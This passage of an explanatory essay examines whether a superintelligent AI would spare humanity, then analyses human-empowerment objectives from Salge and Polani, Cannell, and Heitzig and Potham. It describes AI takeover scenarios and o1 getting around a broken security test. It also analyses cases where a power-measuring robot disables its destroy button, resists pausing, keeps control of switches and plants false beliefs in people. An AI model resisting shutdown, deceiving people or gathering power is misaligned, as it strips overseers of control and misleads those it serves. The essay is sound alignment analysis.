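A related hope is that an AI would preserve humans as part of its own history, much as people preserve old buildings. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would want to. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they argue that such a wish wouldn't help people much anyway, because an AI could satisfy it with records. It could preserve human brains or store a file of how the atoms in people's bodies were arranged, and it might occasionally run a simulated person in a controlled setting. In the most plausible story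 they can find in which humanity goes on living, which they don't consider a happy ending, distant aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes.

If the AI's motive is to preserve history, a sufficiently detailed record seems to be enough, because the past no longer changes. That motive would then secure none of the four kinds of preservation, unless a stored scan counts as a survivor. A record is less adequate for curiosity, because a curious AI may want to know what people will do next, which no archive contains.

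### If the AI wants more than one thing

The efficiency argument works best against an AI that tries to get as much as possible of a single quantity and never has enough. An actual AI could easily have several motives, one of them being to have humans around. If w is the weight of that motive and c is what the AI gives up elsewhere by keeping humans, both measured in the AI's own terms, it keeps them when

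w > c

In *Can the AI be satisfied*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one insatiable motive is enough to cause trouble. People want only so much oxygen, but many would keep improving the world as long as they saw easy ways to do it, so their wants as a whole have no limit. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they describe an AI with 200 strange wants, including a non-human taste for symmetry and a fondness for code that uses memory elegantly. An AI with more wants is more likely to have at least one that can never be fully satisfied.

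That shows such an AI would always have a use for more resources, but not that it would sacrifice all its other goals to get them. The mixed fate of chimpanzees illustrates both points, since it depends on how much people care about them and how much they must give up to protect them.

Yudkowsky and Soares's second reply, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, is harder to answer. Because motives mix, an AI with something like curiosity and something like a conservationist's instinct might alter humanity to its own taste before preserving it, just as nature lovers might remove the mosquitoes that kill children. Even a small wish for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals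 count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The examples mainly challenge the idea that people would live well and keep control, since people survive in several of them.

### If it can have enough

Diminishing returns help humans more than a mixture of motives alone does. Suppose that what the AI learns from its equipment grows only as the square root of the sunlight powering it, where one unit is the sunlight that falls on Earth. The first unit adds 1 to what the AI learns, the second adds 0.41, and the last of two billion adds about 1/90,000. At that point, humans would be worth the sunlight they use even if they taught the AI very little, provided that it values learning about humans separately from everything else.

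Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would ever settle down in this way. One that wanted only to paint a particular car red could keep spending resources on becoming more certain that the car was red and on defending it against anyone with blue paint. They also imagine an AI that loves cheesecake. It spends a million years and a galaxy trying every plausible recipe, until the improvements are negligible. It then turns the remaining galaxies into cheesecake made with the best recipe, because its returns from eating haven't diminished. This warning applies more to an AI that has curiosity among other goals than to one that wants only to learn.

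Even an AI that wanted only the resources of a few solar systems would start on Earth, and if it was indifferent to people, its easiest first move might be to strip the planet. Yudkowsky adds in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a lazy AI might find that the easiest way to get an acceptable result was to build another AI that wasn't lazy. He also expects companies to discard any AI that is content to sit in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, because they want AIs that can cure cancer.

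His evidence is OpenAI's model o1. In a security test, the computer that o1 was meant to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the computer itself and read the secret file. That is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence of an unlimited appetite, because the task had a clear end. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests instead that the motives an AI picks up by accident may well take little to satisfy, with some kinds of reward-seeking as the leading candidate.

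### If keeping humans costs almost nothing

Yudkowsky accepts that Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light, which he compares to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. Nor would he pay $77 for a cookie he could buy for less elsewhere. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, but that result assumes that both continue to exist, and it didn't stop people from slaughtering horses once cars replaced them.

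An AI would still need a reason to spare people, but sparing them would take so little that a weak reason would be enough, and a curious AI might have one. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people physically alive would set an AI back extremely little, mostly by slightly slowing its industrial expansion. A commenter on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that sparing them would delay it by closer to a month than a year. The commenter argued that even a tiny preference about humans would therefore matter more than the resources. That preference could be for or against keeping humans alive, and the commenter still thought that an AI takeover had something like a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

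The delay may matter more than the sunlight. If an AI discounts later learning by 1% a year, it would lose about one part in 1,200 of its total discounted learning by putting everything off for a month. That is over a million times what it would lose by giving up Earth's sunlight. A more patient AI would lose less from the delay.

An AI that values every bit of learning equally has no reason to leave Earth to humans just because doing so would take a small share of its resources. If it would learn more from Earth as a laboratory than as a home for humans, it does better with the laboratory, however much it controls elsewhere. The small share helps people only if the AI gets diminishing returns from everything else, or if it separately wants humans to exist.

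Even if an AI wanted only to keep humans alive, it could do so with far less energy than it would give up by leaving Earth alone. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so by Yudkowsky's arithmetic all eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the planet. The AI could supply that much and take the rest, or use even less by keeping only a few thousand people alive. Curiosity would give it a reason to leave people their planet only if it wanted to study people living freely on it.

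## The case for making human empowerment the goal

A curious AI would keep people alive only while they taught it something, or while they barely got in its way. An AI with the goal of human empowerment would have a more direct reason to keep them alive, because a dead person has zero empowerment. A death lowers the AI's score even if the person had nothing to teach it.

Suppose the AI serves one person, who has 3 bits of empowerment at every step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the person lives indefinitely, the discounted total is 3 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 300 bits. If they die after ten steps, it is about 29. The AI can't make up the difference by using the person's atoms for something else, because nothing it builds adds to the score unless it gives the person more control. Keeping the person alive in a tank where their actions have no effect would score the same as letting them die.

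So this objective favours keeping the people it covers alive and in control of their lives, though it has no term for whether they live well. And death is still only a finite loss. Suppose an operation would double the number of outcomes a person can bring about, raising their empowerment from b bits to b + 1 for good, but has a probability p of killing them at once. The AI would favour the operation if

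(1 − p)(b + 1) > b

which means p < 1/(b + 1). For someone with 3 bits, that allows any risk below 25%. For someone with 20 bits, it allows any risk below about 5%. Many people would want better odds.

### An alternative to the Three Laws

Under the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 story, a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless that would break the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) agree with the aim of these laws but doubt that a robot could apply them as worded, because even lawyers argue about what counts as harm, and a robot's body and senses are very different from a person's. They also consider a kill switch too crude, since stopping a robot in the middle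 of a vital task could hurt someone.

Polani had helped to define empowerment in 2005, and he and Salge proposed that the robot compute three versions of it. Each is the capacity of a channel from somebody's actions to somebody's sensors:

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Nearest law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The human's | The human's | First (protect people) |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The human's | The robot's | Second (obey) |
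| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Third (protect itself) |

In one of their simulations, a laser beam stops a person from crossing a room but doesn't affect the robot, whose body can block it. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. The robot doesn't need to be programmed with the information that the laser is bad or that the person wants to get by. Blocking the beam raises the person's empowerment only when the person is close enough to cross within the few steps that the calculation covers. Standing right beside the person lowers their empowerment, since the robot is then in the way.

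Another simulation has a safety mechanism that turns the robot off whenever it comes within a fixed distance of the person. The robot's own empowerment is zero inside that distance, so a robot that cared only about its own empowerment would keep away from people. Transfer empowerment, however, is higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, because the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it. This is also where the robot's own empowerment begins to fall. Salge and Polani observe that control over something shared is limited, so when one party gains control, the other loses it.

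Transfer empowerment also rises when the robot reacts reliably. For a robot programmed to copy the person's movements whenever it could see them, the best positions were within sight of the person but outside the shutdown zone. A person could learn to steer such a robot by gesture, without a shared language.

A robot that uses all three quantities has to weigh them against each other. In an earlier dungeon game by Guckelsberger and Salge, enemies threatened to kill both the player and a computer-controlled companion. The companion, which acted on a weighted sum of different kinds of empowerment, first dodged its own death, then rescued the player, and then dealt with the remaining threat to itself. Asimov's order would have put the player first, but the player had enough health to survive the delay and ended up with a living companion. Under a strict order of priority with human empowerment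 first, the other two quantities would almost never count, because some action can nearly always raise human empowerment slightly.

Salge and Polani suspect that a long enough horizon would settle the weights. They imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth perish. Without robots, people could do less for years, so a far-sighted robot that maximised human empowerment would scratch the person. The robot would then protect itself and respond to people just by maximising human empowerment. The simulations can't test this conjecture because their horizon is only two or three steps. A robot with such a short horizon might stop a bullet, but it would see no point in an environmental law that restricts people now to prevent damage later.

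They don't present the three quantities as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and their simulations involve one robot and one person. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the approach to whole populations.

### Cannell's argument

Salge and Polani wanted a guide for robots that also had jobs to do. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, goes further by proposing human empowerment as the main goal of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people in every area.

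Cannell starts from *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as resources and continued existence. People usually cite it as a reason to fear AI, but Cannell also uses it to argue for a way to make AI safe. If power helps with almost any goal, it will help people with theirs, whatever those are, so a safe AI "simply needs to empower us".

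He argues that at least one of the following must be true:

1. Agents in realistic environments do not converge on seeking empowerment.
2. An approximate drive for empowerment is not useful for AGI.
3. AGI will not learn models of itself and of others.
4. The only difference between an altruistic AGI and a selfish one is that the altruistic one maximises other agents' empowerment instead of its own.

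Cannell thinks convergence is intuitively obvious and well supported, and adds that if it failed, that would be good news in another way. If agents do converge on empowerment, a drive that approximates it should be useful to an AGI. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) gives this some theoretical support by showing that a term in the formula for an idealised learning agent can be read as a form of empowerment. Cannell also doubts that an AGI could have a powerful model of the world that left out itself and everyone else.

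As he describes them, both kinds of agent learn to predict many possible futures. In each future they find a particular agent, estimate its empowerment and favour plans that make the estimate high. The selfish AI looks for itself, while the altruistic AI looks for people and so pursues human empowerment.

Cannell calls this a form of the golden rule, in which the altruistic AI does for a person whatever that person would want if they were selfish or sufficiently far-sighted. He also expects an AI to understand others partly by reusing its model of itself, as a chess player predicts an opponent's move by considering what he himself would play in the same position.

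He argues that if the two designs are this similar, nearly every technical objection to the altruistic one also applies to the selfish one. Anyone who fears that an AI could maximise its own power should therefore grant that an AI could maximise ours. This is true of some objections. If no machine could estimate empowerment over long periods, for example, neither design would be possible. But others apply only to the altruistic one. An AI has direct access to its own actions, but it has to work out who is human, what they can do and what they perceive, which Salge and Polani describe as far from trivial. An objection that human empowerment is bad for humans also doesn't apply to the selfish design.

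A commenter under the post pointed out that all four statements could be false, which is logically correct. Power could be useful for most goals, and an AGI could understand both itself and us, yet still have a different goal, such as getting high marks from its trainers. Cannell's argument is more persuasive as a claim about design. Someone who knew how to build an AI that maximised its own empowerment would have to change only one part to build one that maximised ours, though getting either goal into a trained system is a separate problem.

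Cannell acknowledges that an altruistic AI would also start by gathering power, because it could then do more for people. For some time, nobody could tell it from a selfish one by what it said or did. He expects the two to diverge later, for example over whether to help people upload their minds to computers.

### Does planning for power approximate planning for everything else?

Cannell's hopes depend on how closely power stands in for what people want. In the comments he puts the claim as a limit. Let wₜ be the state of the world at time t, V(wₜ) how good that state is by a person's values, and P(wₜ) how much power the person has in it. Let f be a planner that returns the best course of action for whatever total it receives. Then, as γ approaches 1,

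f( Σ γᵗ P(wₜ) ) ≈ f( Σ γᵗ V(wₜ) )

When the planner cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, the best plan for power is approximately the best plan for the person's values.

A small example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a person can either enjoy 10 units of something now and 1 unit at every later step, or spend the first step gaining skills and enjoy 2 units at every later step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the totals are 19 and 18, so enjoying it now is slightly better. At γ = 0.99, they are 109 and 198, so gaining skills is much better. The result is the same whether the units are paintings or scientific discoveries. The example assumes that skills yield more of whatever the person wants, and Cannell's claim assumes much the same about power in general.

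The argument also assumes that a person's values behave like a single score that adds up over time, and that people are patient enough for the limit to apply to them. P and V must also refer to the same person, which gets difficult if that person changes a great deal over the centuries. Cannell concedes that the convergence holds only for some values and fails for someone who wants to die. He also says that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want.

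He refers to "convergence to empowerment theorems" as support, but the limit itself is a conjecture. He doesn't prove it or say how large the error behind the ≈ sign could be. The best-known theorems in this area come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E [ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some range of possible goals, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and V*_R is the highest total reward an agent starting from s could expect. POWER therefore measures how well the agent could do from s, averaged over many goals. Turner and colleagues prove that when an environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In one of their examples, an agent can settle permanently in any of eleven states, one of which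 is shutdown. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, every state is equally likely to be the best place to settle, so a very patient agent avoids shutdown under 10/11 of the reward functions.

Avoiding shutdown serves those goals, but they differ on which of the other ten states to settle in. Cannell's limit requires them to lead to the same whole plan. Suppose a person stands in a hallway with ten rooms behind one-way doors. From there they can reach eleven outcomes, counting staying put, which is about 3.5 bits. Inside any room they have one outcome and 0 bits. To maximize power, they would stay in the hallway forever. If they value only being in the seventh room, at 1 unit per step, they would lose 99 units by staying in the hallway at γ = 0.99, and the loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Cannell's claim is about complex, realistic environments,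 which may contain fewer dead ends, but he states no condition that excludes them.

Two-way doors remove the conflict. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in a single step either way, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A far-sighted planner would therefore be nearly indifferent to which room the person chose. It also wouldn't know which room to recommend, but an assistant that empowers people can leave that choice to them.

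POWER also differs from empowerment measured in bits, so a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows, whereas POWER does.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) comes closer to what Cannell needs, because its theorem is about an assistant and a human. It uses effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. For γ close enough to 1, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the person's reward, averaged over many possible reward functions. The proof assumes that the reward functions are spread evenly over the possible states, that every state is reachable, and that the person tends to choose better actions over worse ones.

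This supports a weaker claim, that high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward across possible goals. But a particular person's goals may not be average. Suppose an assistant's help would be worth 5 units under each of four possible goals, and a new policy makes it worth 9, 9, 9 and 1. The average rises from 5 to 7, but a person with the fourth goal is much worse off. A lower bound also doesn't show that the plan with the most empowerment is the plan with the most reward.

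### Helping without knowing what people value

The proposal is attractive mainly because an AI could help people without first learning what they value. Those values are hard to learn because people act against their own goals, change them, or don't know what they are. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) adds that a person's preferences can't be uniquely inferred from behaviour even in principle, since different preferences can fit the same evidence. An AI that confidently pursued a slightly wrong account of human values could do great damage. Cannell worries especially about an AI that locks in such an account, because values drift and any error in predicting them compounds.

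Suppose an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a child will want to be a doctor, 30% a farmer, 20% a painter and 10% a sailor. If it prepares the child only for medicine, it has a 60% chance of being wrong. If it can keep all four careers open, it doesn't need to guess. This approach is most attractive when the AI's guess is poor and options are easy to keep open. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes roughly that an AI should lean further towards preserving a person's options as its confidence about their preferences falls. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to writing assistants, which learn to fill in the predictable text and leave the real choices to the user.

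Designers can't avoid value judgements, though. If the robot's model of a person includes only their position, it will protect only their freedom to move. Salge and Polani note that the abilities the robot protects depend heavily on which human senses designers choose to model. They also have to choose the horizon. Cannell's title includes "almost" because he claims convergence only for long-term goals. He therefore suggests that the AI learn people's short-term wants in the ordinary way, which he thinks is much easier.

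### Cannell's reply on Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it. A school that pays teachers by exam results may raise scores without educating pupils better. A superintelligence would optimise far harder than any school, so a small gap between empowerment and what people want could become enormous.

Cannell replies that empowerment is the exception among proxies. Other proxies fail because the best plan for the proxy diverges from the best plan for the real goal as optimization increases. With empowerment, he argues, the two plans converge as the agent plans further ahead, which makes it the most robust proxy possible. He adds that experiments suggest this convergence is fast compared with a human lifetime, and that an approximation of empowerment bad enough to prevent it would hamper a selfish AI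 just as much.

This reply depends on the convergence claim being true. It also concerns power in the everyday sense, while an AI would be maximising a formula. Another commenter imagined an AI that makes a person sit at a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Suppose the box has 20 switches and each setting of them leads to a different future, but the person doesn't know which setting leads to which. There are 2²⁰ settings, so the person has 20 bits of empowerment. They would have the same amount if every switch were clearly labelled, because the formula counts the futures their actions can select, whether or not they can select one on purpose.

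Cannell had noticed a related problem. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the simple formula counts that money as under your control, even though you could never work out what to type. He proposes counting only actions that an agent could feasibly find with its limited computing ability. That would deal with the box too, since a person who can't tell the switches apart can't use them to get anything in particular.

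He expects any powerful AI to solve this problem anyway. It probably would for its own empowerment, because an AI that counted money behind an unguessable password as available to itself would plan badly and have a strong reason to correct the mistake. But an AI that overestimated *human* empowerment in the same way could still plan well while rating the person at the box as highly empowered.

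## The case for a measure of power built on human goals

The person at the box of unlabelled switches has 20 bits of empowerment but doesn't know how to use them. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, address this problem with a measure based on the things a person might want and how likely the person would be to get each of them by trying. They proposed it in August 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and gave it a firmer mathematical basis a year later, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

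One objection to empowerment is that channel capacity, the quantity behind it, doesn't measure whether people can reach their goals or account for the mistakes they make. Another is that it describes one person at a time, so it gives no guidance on how a robot that affects many people should share power among them.

A November 2026 follow-up that Heitzig co-wrote, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, shows how badly the first omission can turn out. A person has four possible goals and three moves, and an assistant chooses what those moves control. The assistant can give the person a board of seven toggles unrelated to the goals and block the way to all four. The person can then flip one toggle or none at each move, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The assistant can instead freeze the board and let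 the person go to any goal, which allows only 13 histories (four goals, each reached at one of three moves, or no goal), or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the useless board, and adding toggles would increase the board's advantage.

### From one goal to one person's power

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as the set of world states in which a person has what they want. The robot, their word for the AI system, needs a model of how the world works, a list of goals that people might have, and a model of how each person would pursue each goal, mistakes included. It doesn't need to know which of these goals anyone actually has.

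The first quantity is *goal-attainment capability*, C. For a person in state s and a possible goal g,

C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds

C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended without it

C(s, g) = γₕ E[ C(s′, g) ] otherwise

where s′ is the next state and γₕ is the person's discount factor. C is therefore the discounted probability of reaching the goal. Somebody with an 80% chance of getting what they want in exactly two steps, and otherwise no chance, has a capability of 0.99² × 0.8, or about 0.78.

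This formula comes mainly from the *recursion* axiom, under which a person's capability now may depend only on the possible capabilities one step later and their probabilities. Together with a standard independence axiom, recursion implies that C is some kind of average over what could happen next. The axioms don't determine which kind, so Heitzig and Potham take the simplest and call this a pragmatic choice.

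*Individual power*, I, combines a person's capabilities for all their possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ [ C(s, g₁)^ζ + C(s, g₂)^ζ + … ]

A person who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ (zeta) matters when success is uncertain. Its form follows mostly from an axiom called *delay invariance*, under which a delay that shrinks all of a person's capabilities by the same factor shouldn't change which of two situations gives the person more power. Another axiom, a preference for reliability, makes ζ larger than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, two goals that are certain to succeed are worth 1 bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time are worth log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

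This deals with the box of switches, which is still worth 20 bits if the switches are labelled. Without labels, the person's chance of getting the future they want is 1 in 2²⁰, and the formula gives −20 bits. (The full model requires every state to satisfy at least one possible goal, which stops power from falling below 0.)

### From one person to everyone, now and later

Suppose Ana and Ben live in the same building, and each has four places they might want to go. Ben can always get to all of his, but Ana needs a lift that works half the time to get to any of hers. If we ignore discounting and count only these places as goals, Ben has 2 bits of power and Ana has 0.

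*Aggregate power*, P, combines everybody's individual power:

P(s) = −log₂ [ 2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … ]

Each person adds a term to the sum, and that term shrinks as the person gains power. A smaller sum means a larger P. The least powerful people have the largest terms, so helping them raises P the most, and ξ (xi) sets the strength of this effect. Delay invariance again accounts for much of the formula's form, but a second condition is needed. This can be the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, which here requires P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their positions. A limit on how far one person's gains can make up for another's losses would also suffice.

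When ξ is 1, Ana and Ben together have a P of −log₂(1 + ¼), or about −0.32. The robot can either repair Ana's lift or open a new wing that gives Ben 60 more places to go.

*Long-term power*, L, adds up the future:

L(s₀) = −log₂ E [ ( 2^(−ηP(s₀)) + γᵣ 2^(−ηP(s₁)) + γᵣ² 2^(−ηP(s₂)) + … )^ρ ]

Here γᵣ is the robot's own discount factor. A larger η (eta) makes the robot more reluctant to accept a period of severe weakness in exchange for later power, and a larger ρ (rho) makes it more averse to uncertainty. Delay invariance narrows the possible formulas to three families, one of which is a plain discounted sum. Heitzig and Potham choose the family that penalises unevenness over time, so this part of the measure reflects a value judgement that the axioms don't settle.

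If either job takes one step, the future ends one step after that, γᵣ is 0.9, and η and ρ are both 1, the robot faces this choice:

| | Ana's power afterwards | Ben's power afterwards | P afterwards | L from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair Ana's lift | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.00 | −0.77 |
| Open the new wing for Ben | 0 bits | 6 bits | −0.02 | −1.11 |

A robot that added up everyone's bits would open the wing, because that gives a total of 6 bits, against 4 for the repair, but the repair is better by L. While Ana's own power stayed at 0, P would stay below 0 no matter how many new places Ben gained.

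### The price of one person's last choice

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 to protect what they call a person's last binary choice. If two people have 1 bit each, their terms add up to ½ + ½ = 1. If one person loses that bit, their term alone is 1, so the sum rises and P falls, however much the other person gains. When both have more than 1 bit, trades are possible. If two people have the same large number of options, the robot may take one option from the first in return for giving two more to the second. If the second person already has twice as many options as the first, the robot must give them five.

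*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves a more general result. Cutting one person from 1 bit to 0 cannot be made up for by any gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

At ξ = 1, this protects a person from being reduced to 0 bits for the benefit of one other person, but not for the benefit of two. If three people have 1 bit each, their terms add up to 1.5. Reducing one to 0 bits and raising the other two to 3 bits each lowers the sum to 1.25, so P goes up and the robot favors the change. Protecting one person against eight billion others who started with 1 bit each would require a ξ of about 33.

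The others' starting power also matters, because people who already have plenty of power add little to the sum. If the eight billion have 20 bits each, a ξ of 2 is enough to protect the person's last choice completely. But at ξ = 1, the robot would take that choice away if doing so gave each of the others about a ten-thousandth of a bit more.

Heitzig and Potham worry that readers may find this much aversion to inequality extreme, and defend it as a kind of minimal individual right. But in a large population, the value they used in 2025 looks too weak to count as one. The sum also grows with every additional person, so a birth lowers P even if the child has a lot of power.

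### Why the robot should not maximise fully

The robot doesn't simply take the action that leads to the highest L. It chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

2^(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = −log₂ E [ 2^(−L(s′)) ]

Q is the risk-adjusted long-term power that the robot expects after an action, and β sets how strongly the robot favours the best action. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the best action. Ana's repair is about 1.02 bits better than Ben's new wing, so at β = 5, the value used in the 2025 simulation, the robot makes the repair about 97% of the time.

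In the abstract of a talk on *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig says that a full maximiser would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, relative to its model of the world and this definition of power. He still recommends soft maximisation because the inevitable errors in the model and omissions in the definition would expose a full maximiser to Goodhart's law.

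With a soft policy, the robot sometimes takes an action that it has calculated to be worse. Even at odds of 35 to 1 against the new wing, if there were 35 alternatives as poor, the robot would choose one of them about half the time. The 2025 paper describes a more alarming case, in which the robot comes across switches that would destroy the world. With any finite β, it has some chance of flipping one. If it expects such mistakes, it will at some point stop looking for new switches, and a softer policy makes it stop earlier. But a softer policy also makes it more likely to keep looking by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot plan as if it will be quite error-prone later, and then act with a higher β than it planned for.

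They also mention using L as a limit instead of a goal. A robot could work for its owner as usual but rule out any action that would lower humanity's aggregate power in the long run.

### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham prove several results about how such a robot would behave. All of them concern one person in a very simple situation.

The first is about menus. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but long menus confuse people. Suppose a person is e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as to pick any particular wrong one, where β now describes the person. The menu size that maximises individual power is then

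k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the right option is about 20 times as likely as any given wrong one, and the robot offers 19 options. This menu gives the person 2.4 bits of power, compared with 1.8 bits for a menu of five. But the person gets what they want only 53% of the time with 19 options, against 83% with five. At ζ = 2, the highest-scoring menu always gives the person a success rate of a little over half. Many people would prefer the shorter menu, and a designer who agreed with them would have to raise ζ.

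Human mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants either A or B, gets each order or confirmation wrong 10% of the time, and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability for either goal is 0.891. One request for confirmation raises it to 0.964, because the robot then carries out the wrong order only if the person makes the same mistake twice. A second request lowers it to 0.958, because the extra delay lowers capability more than the extra check raises it. The robot therefore asks once. In the 2025 paper it asks twice, because the formula left out the delay in the final round. This calculation assumes that the robot cares only about the person's present power. The robot does eventually obey, because a choice that never takes effect gives the person no capability.

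The robot also has a reason to make binding promises. If the person is perfectly rational, committing in advance to what the robot would have done anyway never reduces the person's power and usually increases it. An example from the 2025 paper has two buttons and two tasks, one of which the person wants. If the robot commits to a task for each button, a rational person can get either one and has 1 bit of power. If it does one of the tasks without offering a choice, the person has 0 bits. If it secretly decides what each button will do, the person has to guess and has −1 bit at ζ = 2. So the robot labels the buttons and keeps to the labels, without having to work out which task the person wants.

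### A pause button but no destroy button

The best-known test for a proposal of this kind is whether the AI would let people turn it off. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. The person has more options with the robot's help than without it, and each working button adds one more. In most of the cases they examine, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button.

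Suppose a person has 100 options when the robot is active and 90 when it isn't. A working pause button adds one option, but each step the robot spends paused removes ten. At a discount factor of 0.99, the robot keeps the pause button as long as it expects the person to pause it in fewer than about one step in eleven. Because destruction is permanent, the robot leaves the destroy button working only if it expects the chance of a press to be below roughly one in a thousand per step, by the approximation in the 2026 paper.

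The robot protects itself only because people can do more with its help, as Salge and Polani expected of a far-sighted robot. That motive is reassuring, but the more useful the robot is, the less willing it becomes to be switched off. If the person had 1,000 options with the robot and 900 without it, the robot would accept pausing in only about one step in a hundred, even though its share of the person's options was the same as before. This is because a pause button counts as one option however many others there are.

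The robot in this example also always judges its own helpfulness correctly. People most need an off switch when a machine is wrong about this, and a robot that overestimated its helpfulness would be especially likely to disable both buttons. Heitzig and Potham offer a partial remedy in an appendix, where they suggest that designers could have the robot plan as if it might become corrupted at any time and begin to *minimise* human power. They intend this as protection against system failure in general, but it would presumably also give the robot a reason to leave people a way to destroy it.

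### Side effects they expect

The 2026 paper lists further kinds of behaviour that Heitzig and Potham expect but have not proved. For several of them, the supplement to the 2025 paper has calculations for a small invented situation. These show that the behaviour can occur, but not that it would be typical.

Some of the robot's predicted behavior is welcome. It should drive on the side of the road where people expect it to, because collisions reduce people's power. It should usually divide money equally between two people, at least where power grows in proportion to money or more slowly. If power grew fast enough with money, however, the robot could give everything to one of them.

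The robot would also be very protective. In one example, a person with 100 options could be given a pill that would put them into a permanent coma. Having the pill counts as slightly more choice, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would provide it only if the person's chance of taking it was below about one in a million per step. By the same formula, it would refuse the person a motorcycle that added one option but carried a higher risk of permanent coma than that.

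It might also end up with more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham imagine a row of boxes full of switches that control different aspects of the world. Only the robot can read most of the labels. It hands over the switches that the person can understand and moves on to the next box, keeping the rest because handing them over would take time and do the person no good. It flips its own switches if it has to in order to reach the next box. The measure contains no term for the robot's power, so it penalizes this behavior only if people lose power as a result.

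The most troubling prediction is that the robot may mislead people about one another. In the example, two people each have a single goal and choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each reaches their goal with probability ¾ if both cooperate and ⅙ if both defect. If only one defects, that person is certain to succeed, and the other succeeds with probability ⅓. Each person therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what the other will choose.

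Suppose the robot can decide what each of them believes about the other. With correct beliefs, one defects and the other cooperates, and P is −3.32 (with ζ at 2 and ξ at 1). If the robot lies and convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate and P rises to −1.83, so they are better off by the robot's own measure.

Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when aggregate power goes up. But if a machine steers two people by giving them false beliefs, they are not in control of their lives in the ordinary sense, even if they get what they wanted more often. C measures only whether a person reaches a goal, so it doesn't reflect this loss of control. Heitzig and Potham suggest correcting for this with a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about one another and what the robot expects.

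*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* raises a related difficulty for any goal of this kind. People's goals are partly undetermined and open to influence, and nobody has found a principled line between giving advice and manipulating. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids one version of this problem because it counts every goal on the list whether or not the person has it, so the robot gains nothing directly by talking somebody into an easier one. The measure does not protect people's beliefs in the same way, as the example of the two players shows.

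### Simulations and later tests

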